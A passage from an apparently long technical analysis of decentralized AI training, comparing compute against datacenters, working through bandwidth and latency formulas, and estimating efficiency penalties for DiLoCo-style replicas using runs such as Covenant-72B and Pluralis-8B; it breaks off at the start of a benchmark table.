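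With the corrected speed, Fairwater Atlanta is about 4,400 times faster than the Covenant network. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because Epoch AI's 3e20 figure is theoretical and assumes the entire site runs at 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the site would be about half as fast, and the ratio would fall to 2,200, close to the gap in total FLOP between Covenant-72B and a 1e27 run.

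### Peak speeds, planned runs and number formats

Peak speed especially overstates the compute of decentralized networks, since their chips tend to spend more time waiting. The machines in the Pluralis run had a combined peak of about 4e16 FLOP/s during a stable stretch. Forty days at that speed would come to 1.4e23 FLOP, but the training compute estimated from the model's size and token count is 2.6e22 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. Lidin and colleagues report 94.5% utilization for Covenant-72B, but this is the share of each round that participants spent computing instead of exchanging updates. The run's utilization was about 22% when measured against the chips' 16-bit peak speed.

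Counting planned runs can distort the comparison on both sides. A decentralized project can announce a token target years before reaching it, and a datacenter's capacity can be mistaken for a completed training run. Fairwater Atlanta, for example, could produce 2.6e27 FLOP in 100 days at 3e20 FLOP/s. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP. Counting that run before the model exists would widen the gap to about 3,100 times.

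Estimates of training compute based on chips and running time depend on the number format, because most of Nvidia's recent chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Nesov puts the advantage at 4.4 times for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. An analyst who assumes 8-bit training when the laboratory used 16-bit will therefore overestimate the run's compute by a factor of two on those earlier chips and by more than four on Rubin. The formula 6 × N × D gives the same total for either format.

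## Whether internet links can carry a frontier-scale run

The internet connections that professional sites can buy are probably fast enough for a run of 1e26 FLOP, if the sites compress their updates heavily and synchronize rarely. Home connections are too slow to exchange a whole model trained at that scale, but they may be fast enough for one slice of a pipeline. These conclusions come from a short formula that can be applied to almost any published claim about decentralized training.

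### Link speeds in 2026

Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits.

| Link | Bandwidth in each direction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip in one server (Nvidia B200) | 7,200 Gbit/s | up to a few microseconds |
| Server to server, per chip | 400 Gbit/s | up to a few microseconds |
| Private fibre between sites, per pair of fibres | about 51,000 Gbit/s | 5 microseconds per km |
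| Business internet line | 10 Gbit/s | about 100 milliseconds |
| Median US home broadband | 0.316 Gbit/s down, 0.068 up | tens of milliseconds |

The bandwidths for servers, fibre and business lines are from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The home figures are medians for the first quarter of 2026 from the speed-test company Ookla, as reported in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. Upload speed usually limits home users, because a replica has to send about as much as it receives. The median US home uploads nearly 6,000 times more slowly than a single datacenter chip's network port.

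Some homes have much faster uploads. The median upload speed for AT&T's fibre customers was 321 megabits per second in the first half of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*, and ISPreview gives 277 for France as a whole. ISPreview reports a worldwide average of only 19.9 megabits per second, but this comes from a different, browser-based test and isn't comparable with Ookla's figures.

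It is unclear whether the gap between datacenter and home connection speeds is widening. Nvidia's chip-to-chip links went from 160 gigabytes per second in 2016 to 1,800 on the B200 (counting both directions), or about 35% a year. The fastest server ports went from 100 to 800 gigabits per second over roughly the same period, or about 26% a year. The median US home upload speed tripled in the four years to early 2026, or about 32% a year, while the download speed rose only 15% a year. Home uploads have therefore roughly kept pace recently, but much of that gain came from cable companies reassigning line capacity to uploads, which they can't do indefinitely.

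Private fibre is mostly a question of money. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 4,800 km network joining 23 sites at 6 million gigabits per second and estimated its cost at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. Delay is harder to reduce with money because the speed of light in fibre is fixed. Even inside datacenters, delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware measure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

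### The formula

**synchronization time = data exchanged ÷ (compression ratio × bandwidth)**

The data exchanged is the number of bits before compression. For data parallelism, Epoch AI uses 2 × parameters × 32 bits, where the 2 covers sending and receiving. The resulting synchronization time matters relative to the time each replica spends on local steps between synchronizations. If replicas compute for 40 minutes and then synchronize for 10, they spend 80% of their time computing. If the software can do both at once, synchronizing adds almost no time.

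Over private fibre, sites can exchange updates in so much less time than they take to process a batch that they need neither compression nor local steps. Epoch AI's 23-site network would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, one exchange would take 0.19 seconds plus 24 milliseconds of delay, while processing a batch would take nearly 5 seconds. Over a 10-gigabit internet line with a delay of 100 milliseconds, sites could synchronize a model of at most about 560 million parameters in under a second. Nvidia has tested training over private links on a smaller scale, with a 340-billion-parameter model split between two datacenters 1,000 km apart.

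### From 5,000 years to a few months

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 updates. With plain data parallelism over a home upload of 60 megabits per second, each update requires

2 × 671e9 × 32 ÷ 60e6 ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or a little over 8 days. All the updates together take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. The table shows how much of this each method removes.

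| Setting | One exchange | Number of exchanges | Total communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years |
| 100 local steps | 8.3 days | 2,350 | 53 years |
| 100 local steps, 4 bits instead of 32 | 25 hours | 2,350 | 6.7 years |
| 100 local steps, Covenant-72B's compression ratio of 146 | 82 minutes | 2,350 | 133 days |

Finally, communication can overlap with computing. In Streaming DiLoCo, a refinement of DiLoCo, the replicas exchange one part of the model at a time and continue training while the data travels. If the computing in this example took 100 days, overlap would shorten the run from 233 days to 133. Overlap can never save more than half the time, because the run still takes as long as the slower of computing and communication.

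Pluralis used a different form of overlap. Every 20 updates, the machines on a slice averaged 5% of its parameters in the background, so they averaged each parameter once every 400 updates. Each machine kept training before the average arrived. Overwriting its parameters with the average would have discarded that training, so the software added only the difference between the average and the machine's earlier values.

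The 5,000-year figure describes a situation that would never occur. A replica of this model needs about 10.7 terabytes of memory, as much as 134 H100s have, and nobody with that much hardware would connect it to a home line. At 10 gigabits per second, the compressed exchange takes 29 seconds instead of 82 minutes. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token. The network must still carry updates for all 671 billion, so training takes about 18 times as much communication per FLOP as it would for a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

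### Checking the formula against two runs

INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and exchanged 8-bit updates, or 160 gigabits per synchronization. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes, enough for 100 local steps, and then synchronized for 7. That implies an effective speed of 380 megabits per second, which is plausible for servers on ordinary internet links. Lidin and colleagues report that synchronization took 8.3 minutes with about 14 nodes, so the nodes spent 82% of their time computing. At 60 megabits per second, each synchronization would have taken 44 minutes, longer than the computing.

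Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more. Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending one number in 64, at 14 bits instead of 32, made each update about 146 times smaller, reducing it from 288 gigabytes to about 2. According to Lidin and colleagues, exchanging updates therefore took only 70 seconds, and participants spent 94.5% of each round computing.

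However, the link speeds they publish are too slow for that. At 110 megabits per second, uploading a 2-gigabyte update takes 143 seconds, twice the time they report for the whole exchange. Downloading 20 such updates at 500 megabits per second takes more than 10 minutes. A smaller run they cite, with 8 billion parameters and 15 participants, has the same problem. They report 12 seconds for its exchange, but the upload alone should have taken 16.

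Links eight times as fast would roughly fit both runs. Perhaps the speeds were in mega*bytes* per second, or the limit applied to each of a server's eight chips. Either way, a participant could download at about 4 gigabits per second, which few homes can do. If the published speeds were correct and the 70-second figure was wrong, participants would have spent only about 60% of their time computing.

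The run's method of exchanging updates also requires larger downloads as more participants join. Every participant downloaded every selected update, which came to about 39 gigabytes each per round with 20 participants. With 1,000, it would be 2 terabytes, which would take more than an hour to download at 4 gigabits per second. Beyond about 70 participants, it would be quicker for a central service to combine the updates and send everyone the new model. The model is 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so each download would take just under five minutes at the same speed, however many people took part. But everyone would have to trust the service, and someone would have to pay for it.

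### A model with a trillion parameters

Suppose a project trains a trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter on each token, with 1e26 FLOP over 100 days. The formula C = 6 × N × D gives 16.7 trillion training tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run needs about 278,000 updates, one every 31 seconds. A hundred local steps therefore take 52 minutes, and an exchange should take much less time than that.

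| Link speed | No compression | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 146 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbit/s | 12 days | 37 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 18 hours | 2.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours | 13 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s | 43 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 seconds |

A home link is too slow even with the strongest compression. With a compression ratio of 146, the replicas would spend 88% of their time computing at 1 gigabit per second and nearly 99% at 10 gigabits. With a ratio of only 8, they would still spend 80% of their time computing at 10 gigabits, and overlapping communication with computation could recover most of the remaining time.

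These figures assume that traffic per participant doesn't grow with the number of participants. With Covenant's method and 20 participants, each would have to download about 550 gigabytes per round. At 10 gigabits per second, that takes about 7 minutes, which is still acceptable.

A project like this would need about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilization, for example 20 sites with 1,450 chips each. An operator with 1,450 H100s can easily pay for a 10-gigabit line, so bandwidth shouldn't stop pooled rented clusters from reaching 1e26 FLOP. Nobody has tried it, though. Covenant-72B also combined its high compression with 30 local steps, not 100. With 30 steps, the replicas would have about 16 minutes between exchanges, and a 10-gigabit line would still let them spend 95% of their time computing. Infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges also make the model learn somewhat less from the same computation.

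To reach 1e27 FLOP in the same 100 days, the project could train the same model on ten times as many tokens. If the batch size stayed the same, a hundred local steps would last only about 5 minutes. A 1-gigabit link would be too slow even at a ratio of 146. With a 10-gigabit link, the replicas would still spend 88% of the time computing.

### Why faster chips make the network problem harder

The last example shows a general difficulty with growing a decentralized pool. If the organizers add chips or switch to faster ones, the replicas finish their local steps sooner, but the update is as large as before. B200s are about 2.25 times as fast as H100s, so a pool that replaces its H100s with the same number of B200s needs about 2.25 times as much bandwidth to spend the same share of time computing. Otherwise, the organizers have to compress the updates more or synchronize less often.

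This affects one of Epoch AI's more optimistic calculations. INTELLECT-1 could have sent an eighth as much data per parameter by using 4 bits instead of 8 and sending only a quarter of the numbers. According to Epoch AI, the same links could then have supported a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times as much compute, assuming that developers increase tokens in proportion to parameters, as the widely used Chinchilla scaling rule recommends. Overlap would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. The total would be 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 1.5e25 FLOP.

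But a run that much larger needs a faster pool to finish in the same time. Epoch AI calculates in a footnote that if the model is *n* times larger, the work per update grows by a factor of n^1.3, because the batch also grows a little, while the pool's speed has to grow by a factor of n^2. The time between synchronizations therefore shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. For a model eight times as large, it would fall from INTELLECT-1's 38 minutes to 9.

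Epoch AI applies this correction to the gain from overlap but not to the eightfold increase before it. Applying it to both gives a model about 9 times as large as INTELLECT-1, trained with roughly 85 times the compute, or 5e24 FLOP. That is ten times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, but only a twentieth of 1e26. Stronger compression and faster links would have to make up the difference, and both are available. Covenant-72B's compression ratio was already 37 times INTELLECT-1's.

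Datacenters have a milder version of the same problem. Between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and the B200, peak 16-bit speed rose about 18-fold, while the bandwidth between chips rose only sixfold. In Epoch AI's model of large training runs, training on H100s stops being efficient at a smaller scale than training on the older A100s, because the H100's memory and network links improved less than its arithmetic speed.

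### Pipelines and delay

Most of a pipeline's traffic is activations, which local steps don't reduce. In Pluralis-8B, a passage of 4,096 tokens produced 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between pipeline stages, or 671 megabits in total. Sending this at the minimum permitted speed of 200 megabits per second would have taken over 3 seconds, while a typical contributor's chip needed about 0.28 seconds to process the passage.

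Pluralis solved this by changing the model. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Pluralis forced every layer's output to be a combination of the same 51 or so fixed patterns. A machine could then send 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next machine could rebuild the activations exactly. This cut the transfer time to about 34 milliseconds.

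Avraham and colleagues argue that pipelines get easier to run over slow links as models grow. Doubling the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token, doubles the traffic between machines. But it quadruples the arithmetic, because the weight matrices double in both dimensions, so the traffic per FLOP halves. Putting more layers on each machine also helps, since activations cross the network only after the last of them. Traffic per FLOP is therefore inversely proportional to the width times the number of layers per machine.

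Memory limits how much a larger model can reduce traffic per FLOP. A trillion-parameter model could have 127 layers and a width of 25,600, which makes each layer nearly as large as the whole of Pluralis-8B. The parameters and gradients for one layer would take about 31 gigabytes at 16 bits, leaving little room for anything else on even a top gaming card with 32. Pluralis put four layers on each contributor's machine. With only one layer per machine, the larger model would need just 20% less traffic per FLOP, despite being five times as wide.

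Even so, a household connection too slow to exchange the whole model could, on paper, keep up with its share of a pipeline. An RTX 5090 would deliver about 4e13 useful FLOP/s at the 20% utilization typical of contributors in the Pluralis run. At that rate, it would process about 850 tokens per second through its layer and, with the same hundredfold compression, upload about 14 megabits per second of activations and gradients. Averaging the parameters by Pluralis's method would add about 20 megabits per second if each update took 31 seconds. The total, about 34 megabits per second, is half the median US upload speed.

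Delay hardly matters for replicas that take many local steps, but it is the bigger worry in a pipeline. Each passage makes two round trips to every slice, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. At the contributors' median delay of 28 milliseconds, this adds about 0.4 seconds for seven slices and 7 seconds for 127. The software can hide the delay by keeping more passages in progress at once, and Pluralis had 745 programs feeding its seven slices. But each additional program puts more load on the shared directory that machines use to find one another.

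The Pluralis measurements suggest that delay already mattered with seven slices. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, while bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference. Avraham and colleagues warn that delay may not explain the whole 40%, because half of the machines with the shortest delays used the L40S, the most productive card in the run, and none of those with the longest did.

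The formula also leaves out unreliable connections. A contributor's share of each averaging round was about 1,450 megabits, which takes 7 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. But rounds often reached the 150-second limit, and took up to eight times longer after outside contributors joined. Slow uploads alone don't explain this. Avraham and colleagues suspect dropped connections, machines leaving partway through and irregular delays. The calculated time is therefore better treated as a minimum for volunteer machines.

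### Pluralis's answer to the sceptics

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) responds to sceptics who argue that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a datacenter, and that training methods need more communication as models grow, so slow links should hinder the largest models most. Long's own figures, 200 megabits per second for internet links and 500 gigabits per second for datacenter links, give an even wider gap of 2,500 times.

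Long accepts the objection for ordinary datacenter software run unchanged over the internet, but replies that nobody has to use that software. Researchers had already trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in a pipeline at 200 megabits per second, with about a twofold slowdown. Long claims that spare copies of each slice of the model and heavy compression would make the slowdown negligible, and that pipelines become more efficient as each machine holds more parameters.

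The runs since then mostly support Long. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are far larger than the model Long cited, and both trained successfully over the internet. But "negligible" was too optimistic for a pipeline on volunteers' machines. Chips were busy only 42% to 50% of the time on the slices open to contributors, compared with 81% to 87% on the slices only Pluralis served. A fast card on a slow connection spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as long waiting for data as computing.

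Long also argues that idle time matters little if people are using their computers for other things anyway. That is reasonable for a gaming PC but not for a rented server, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

Epoch AI, which has no decentralized network to promote, shares Long's optimism about bandwidth. But it cautions that developers haven't tested many of the methods at scale or in combination, and that some won't work. A sceptic still has a good case here, because the step from Covenant-72B to 1e26 FLOP rests on arithmetic rather than tests at that scale.

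### Datacenters have communication limits too

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how far centralized training could grow before moving data took longer than the arithmetic. For a three-month run, they put the limit at about 2e28 FLOP. A company could exceed that limit, but its chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. The limit is about 20 times the likely size of the largest runs of 2026, so it doesn't help decentralized projects catch up today.

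The limit on efficient training is not fixed, because larger batches mean fewer updates and so fewer data exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that if developers can increase batch sizes as quickly as one study suggests, efficient training could continue to about 3e30 FLOP. Epoch AI's plan for a 5e28 FLOP run across 23 linked sites already exceeds the original limit. The plan relies on batches of 1.1 billion tokens and assumes that the coordination inside each site works.

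Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a harder limit, which they call the latency wall. It applies to tensor parallelism, in which the chips have to exchange results after every matrix multiplication. The largest model that can finish on time has

**N = t × B ÷ (80 × L × d)**

parameters, where t is the length of the run in seconds, B the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers and d the delay of each exchange in seconds. With three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the answer is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2e31 FLOP. At an internet delay of 50 milliseconds, the same formula gives about 66 billion parameters and 5e23 FLOP, roughly the size of Covenant-72B, even if bandwidth were unlimited.

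## How much compute is lost when machines are scattered and synchronize rarely

A run spread over about 20 large sites would probably need less than twice the arithmetic of a centralized run to produce an equally good model. A run spread over thousands of small nodes could need six times as much or considerably more, but nobody has tested this. Scattered chips also spend more time idle or running slowly. People making claims about decentralized training often confuse this separate loss with the extra arithmetic.

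### Two losses that multiply

Utilization measures how fast the chips work, while learning efficiency measures how much the model improves per FLOP. If a decentralized run uses 2e24 FLOP to train a model that a datacenter could have matched with 1e24, its learning efficiency is 50%.

**useful FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilization × learning efficiency**

A pool with 25% utilization and 50% learning efficiency delivers 12.5% of its peak as useful FLOP. A datacenter run with 40% utilization and no learning loss delivers 40%, so the pool needs 3.2 times as many chips to finish in the same time. Utilization has to be averaged over the whole run, including the hours when chips are restarting.

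The formula C = 6 × N × D counts all training arithmetic, regardless of how much the model learned from it. Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP is therefore not adjusted for learning efficiency, and the model is somewhat further behind the frontier in useful FLOP than in raw FLOP.

Organizers can often reduce one loss only by increasing the other. Luo and colleagues explain that synchronizing less often reduces waiting but increases drift. Overlapping communication with computing has a similar drawback, because the averages arrive late. *LACCO* (2026), a paper on such overlap, reports results for 16 replicas of a 134-million-parameter model. Ordinary DiLoCo reached a prediction error (loss) of 3.143, while an overlapping variant called Delayed DiLoCo reached 3.353. The method *LACCO* proposes came much closer to ordinary DiLoCo, at 3.154.

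### Idle and slow chips

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could have performed at peak speed. Avraham and colleagues calculate that this is 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves when training a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison covers only speed. The H100 cluster is also a fairly ordinary baseline, since its utilization works out at about 32%. Agora would reach a little over half the speed of a datacenter running at 40% utilization.

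During a stable stretch of the run, utilization was 24% overall. It was 36% to 39% on the first and last slices and 19% to 22% on the slices open to contributors. Slow connections explain part of the difference. Pluralis also kept more machines on the middle slices than it needed, so that departures would not delay the rest. Machines on every slice repeated the forward pass to save memory, which adds about a third to the arithmetic but does not count towards utilization.

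Hardware failures are another cause of idle time, and they get worse with scale. In April 2026, Google DeepMind and Google Research described a remedy in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own replica, and it works as follows:

1. Each learner trains continuously and never waits for the others.
2. A central program, the syncer, collects one part of the model at a time. It proceeds once a minimum number of learners have reported.
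3. If there is time to spare before the learners need the result, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part.
4. The syncer averages the contributions, giving more weight to learners that processed more text, and sends the result back.
5. A learner that broke down receives the updates it missed when it returns.

Google's researchers tested this with simulated failures, assuming each chip fails once a year on average. In a system of 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time that went to useful training steps.

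| Setup | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One group that stops at every failure | 72% | 18% |
| One group that can continue without the failed chips | 88% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 86% |

A system with 16 learners loses about as much time as a single group with a sixteenth of the chips. Reported model quality was comparable to that of ordinary data parallelism on both text and images. The real training runs, however, used only thousands of chips.

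Volunteers leave much more often than datacenter chips fail. The Pluralis run had about 61 contributor machines online for most of five weeks and recorded 607 departures. On average, each machine left once every three and a half days, about 100 times the failure rate in Google's simulation. At that rate, a little over 20,000 such machines would have as many interruptions as 2.4 million datacenter chips.

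### Why replicas that train apart waste work

In ordinary data parallelism, the nodes average their gradients before updating the model, so most of the random differences between passages of text cancel out. With DiLoCo and eight replicas, each replica updates itself using an eighth of the batch. Its gradients are noisier, so its weights move partly in a useful direction and partly in a random one. Each node then starts the next step from a slightly different model, and the replicas drift further apart. Averaging them later removes much of the random movement, but the chips have already used FLOP to produce it.

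*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) makes this argument mathematically for a simplified model, in which several replicas generate more noise than one replica with the same total batch. The drift also depends on the learning rate. In *NoLoCo*'s (2025) experiments, replicas differed most near the end of warm-up, when the learning rate peaked, and became more similar as it fell. In Agora, the copies of each slice drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved. Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 updates instead of 20 might have helped.

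Drift is only part of the problem, because replicas lose something even if they average after every step (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026, *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*). Suppose that an optimizer keeps only the direction of each change, and that two replicas compute gradients of +3 and −1 for the same parameter. If they average the gradients first, they get +1, and the parameter takes a full step. If each replica applies the optimizer first, their steps are +1 and −1, which average to zero. AdamW, the optimizer in most of the runs discussed here, rescales gradients more gently but has the same weakness.

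In a test with 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, averaging after every step raised AdamW's loss from 2.880 to 3.157, and averaging every 30 steps raised it only slightly more, to 3.208. The comparison is rough because the two setups combined the replicas differently, but it suggests that faster links would undo little of this increase unless the nodes went back to averaging gradients.

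### The penalty with up to eight replicas

The most careful study of how the penalty changes with scale is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas took 30 local steps between synchronizations, and every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination.

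Differences in loss can be converted into compute. With ordinary data parallelism, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows in proportion to N², so the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.0477, where C is compute. Making up for a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 23% more compute.

| Parameters | Loss increase, 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute penalty, 8 replicas |
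|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 550 million | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.25 times |

The penalty shrinks steadily as models grow. If the trend lines that Charles and colleagues fitted to these results continued, eight replicas would match ordinary data parallelism at about 10 billion parameters, and a frontier model would have no penalty.

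Results from larger models cast some doubt on this. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, but with no more than four replicas. According to the trend lines, four replicas should have beaten data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, but their loss was 0.29% higher, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. Poor settings might explain this, since the researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them. Even so, 0.29% corresponds to only about 6% more compute. A run with very few replicas, such as Core Automation's two-site run, should lose almost no compute.

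The penalty also depends on the baseline. DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary data parallelism at every model size, because its second optimizer helps even when there is nothing to average. A datacenter can use that optimizer too. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, the penalty for eight replicas of the 2.4-billion-parameter model rises from 1.25 to 1.36.

The study also found that DiLoCo tolerated larger batches than data parallelism, which makes it easier to use many chips at once. With up to four replicas, it still performed well when trained on 16 times the usual amount of text.

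The evidence on local steps is more mixed. Charles and colleagues tested up to 300 local steps between synchronizations and found that larger models suffered less from long gaps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested up to 1,000, and its results suggest the opposite. The longest gap hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. The two results may both be right, because the tests covered different ranges and the smallest model in the second set was trained on different text. Most bandwidth calculations assume 100 local steps, which is within the range that worked well.

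### From eight replicas to ten thousand

Epoch AI summarizes the results of Charles and colleagues as a compute penalty of 1.5 times for eight replicas, and extends it to larger pools. The simplest way to do this is to assume that every doubling of the number of replicas, M, multiplies the penalty by the same amount. The penalty is then M^k, and the eight-replica result fixes k:

8^k = 1.5, so k = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 8 ≈ 0.195

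For 10,000 replicas, the penalty is 10,000^0.195, or about 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it depends heavily on the penalty at eight replicas. If that penalty is 1.25, as in the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the same method gives 2.7 at 10,000 replicas.

Ten thousand replicas is also 1,250 times as many as the study tested. Belilovsky and colleagues have since tested up to 96, using a 512-million-parameter model and 30 local steps. At eight replicas, their loss with AdamW increased by 1.7%, which agrees with the older study. At 64, the loss was 2.881, nearly the same as the 2.880 they had reached with ordinary data parallelism on a 178-million-parameter model, using less than an eighth of the compute. The compute penalty at 64 replicas was therefore about 8.3 times, while Epoch AI's formula predicts 2.25 times.

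The formula fails here because each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by more than the last. AdamW's loss rose by 0.035 between 8 and 16 replicas, 0.059 between 16 and 32, and 0.096 between 32 and 64. The DiLoCo results in *LACCO* show the same acceleration between 2 and 16 replicas.

Both sets of experiments kept the total batch fixed, so each replica's share shrank as the number of replicas grew. A frontier run would have a larger batch to divide, but 10,000 replicas splitting a batch of 60 million tokens would get only 6,000 tokens each per step, compared with about 21,000 for each of the 96 replicas in the test.

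How much compute is lost depends heavily on the optimizer. Belilovsky and colleagues also tried SOAP and SPlus, which spread the noise in each update more evenly. AdamW concentrates noise in a few directions, which tend to be those where a small error raises the loss most. With 64 replicas, the loss curved at least 460 times as sharply along AdamW's noisiest direction as along a random one, compared with 1.5 times for SPlus.

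| 64 replicas compared with a centralized run | Compute penalty |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's formula | 2.25 |
| AdamW against centralized AdamW | about 8.3 |
| SPlus against centralized AdamW | none |
| SPlus against centralized SOAP | about 2 |

SPlus with 64 replicas reached a loss of 2.646, the same as centralized AdamW. But centralized SOAP reached 2.563, and a company with a datacenter can switch optimizers too, so the match with AdamW doesn't show that scattering the replicas loses no compute. Interpolating between SOAP's results for the two model sizes gives a penalty of about 2.

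Other fixes use fewer resources. The method in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* keeps AdamW on each node but evens out the averaged update before applying it. After adjusting one AdamW setting, Belilovsky and colleagues used this method with 64 replicas and got a loss of 2.702, much closer to the centralized result.

The penalty at 10,000 replicas could therefore be higher or lower than 6. That estimate is probably far too low for plain AdamW, but it could be too high for a very large model trained with the newer optimizers, since the penalty for SPlus at 64 replicas fell by more than half from the smaller to the larger model tested. Both models have less than a thousandth of the parameters of a frontier model.

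### What Agora's loss curve measures

Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a reference run on a dedicated cluster and found that the two loss curves stayed close, with the reference slightly lower. The reference run used the same compressed activations and infrequent averaging as Agora, so the comparison isolates the effect of mixed and unreliable machines. It doesn't measure how much better an ordinary datacenter run would have learned. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 updates, fewer than half of Agora's 60,000.

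Agora's final loss of 2.41 is also hard to compare with other models' losses because training may have ended before its learning rate had fully decayed. Pluralis planned to lower the rate gradually over 154,900 updates. If the run followed that schedule, the rate was still at about 63% of its peak when training ended. Models usually improve noticeably as the rate falls to its minimum.

In tests of unreliable machines with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated some machines being ten times faster than others. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging, and it recovered fully once the failing machines had left. A middle slice of Pluralis-8B typically had 16 machines, so participation fell below that threshold if more than two missed a round. The software therefore made a machine leave if it failed two of its last three rounds. Connection problems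 made the copies drift apart around updates 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, but the drift had no measurable effect on the loss.

Pluralis also encountered the replica penalty in practice. The last slice was the bottleneck of the run, but the company decided not to add to its 16 machines because it judged that more copies would drift apart and slow the learning by more than the extra speed would make up for.

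### When a node has no room for the model

When every node holds a full copy of the model, as in DiLoCo, a node with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of GPU memory can fit about 40 billion parameters. Using the server's ordinary memory as well, as Covenant's participants did, raises this limit somewhat. Among recent optimizers, SOAP and SPlus lower the limit because they store more data per parameter than Muon.

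A pool of such servers can keep growing, but its model can't. The organizers can use the extra compute only by training on more text. Training a 40-billion-parameter model with 1e26 FLOP would take

1e26 ÷ (6 × 40e9) ≈ 417 trillion tokens,

or about 10,000 tokens per parameter. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, has 15 trillion tokens, so the run would go through it 28 times. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Developers often overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheaper to use, but not by a factor of 500. Most of the compute in such a run would teach the model very little.

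The memory limit hardly matters for large sites. A trillion-parameter replica needs about 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 H100s, and a site with 1,450 H100s has about seven times that.

Smaller nodes can take part only if the organizers slice the model. Slicing also helps by reducing the number of replicas. The Pluralis run had about 104 machines at a time but only 8 to 16 copies of each slice. If 10,000 gaming cards each held one layer of a 127-layer model, there would be about 79 copies of each layer, and Epoch AI's formula would give a penalty of 2.3 instead of 6.

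Training on scattered machines lowers utilization and restricts the model. Pluralis's method of compressing activations left 8.6 billion trainable parameters in a model that would normally have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found no harm from this in their smaller tests.

The table multiplies the two losses for four hypothetical runs. The utilization figures for the small nodes come from Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. The learning efficiencies all come from Epoch AI's formula and leave out any loss from compression.

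| Run | Utilization | Learning efficiency | Useful share of peak | Chips needed, relative to a datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One datacenter | 40% | 100% | 40% | 1 |
| 20 sites with 1,450 H100s each | 40% | 56% | 22% | 1.8 |
| 3,600 eight-chip servers, each with a full replica | 22% | 20% | 4.5% | 9 |
| 10,000 gaming cards in a 127-slice pipeline | 20% | 43% | 8.5% | 4.7 |

The last column compares chips of equal peak speed. The row for 3,600 servers is the least certain because it is the furthest extrapolation and leaves out the cap on model size. The figure for 20 sites is much more reliable because researchers have tested similar numbers of replicas.

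### Whether Covenant-72B matched centralized training

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. They compared it with LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on seven standard tests.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
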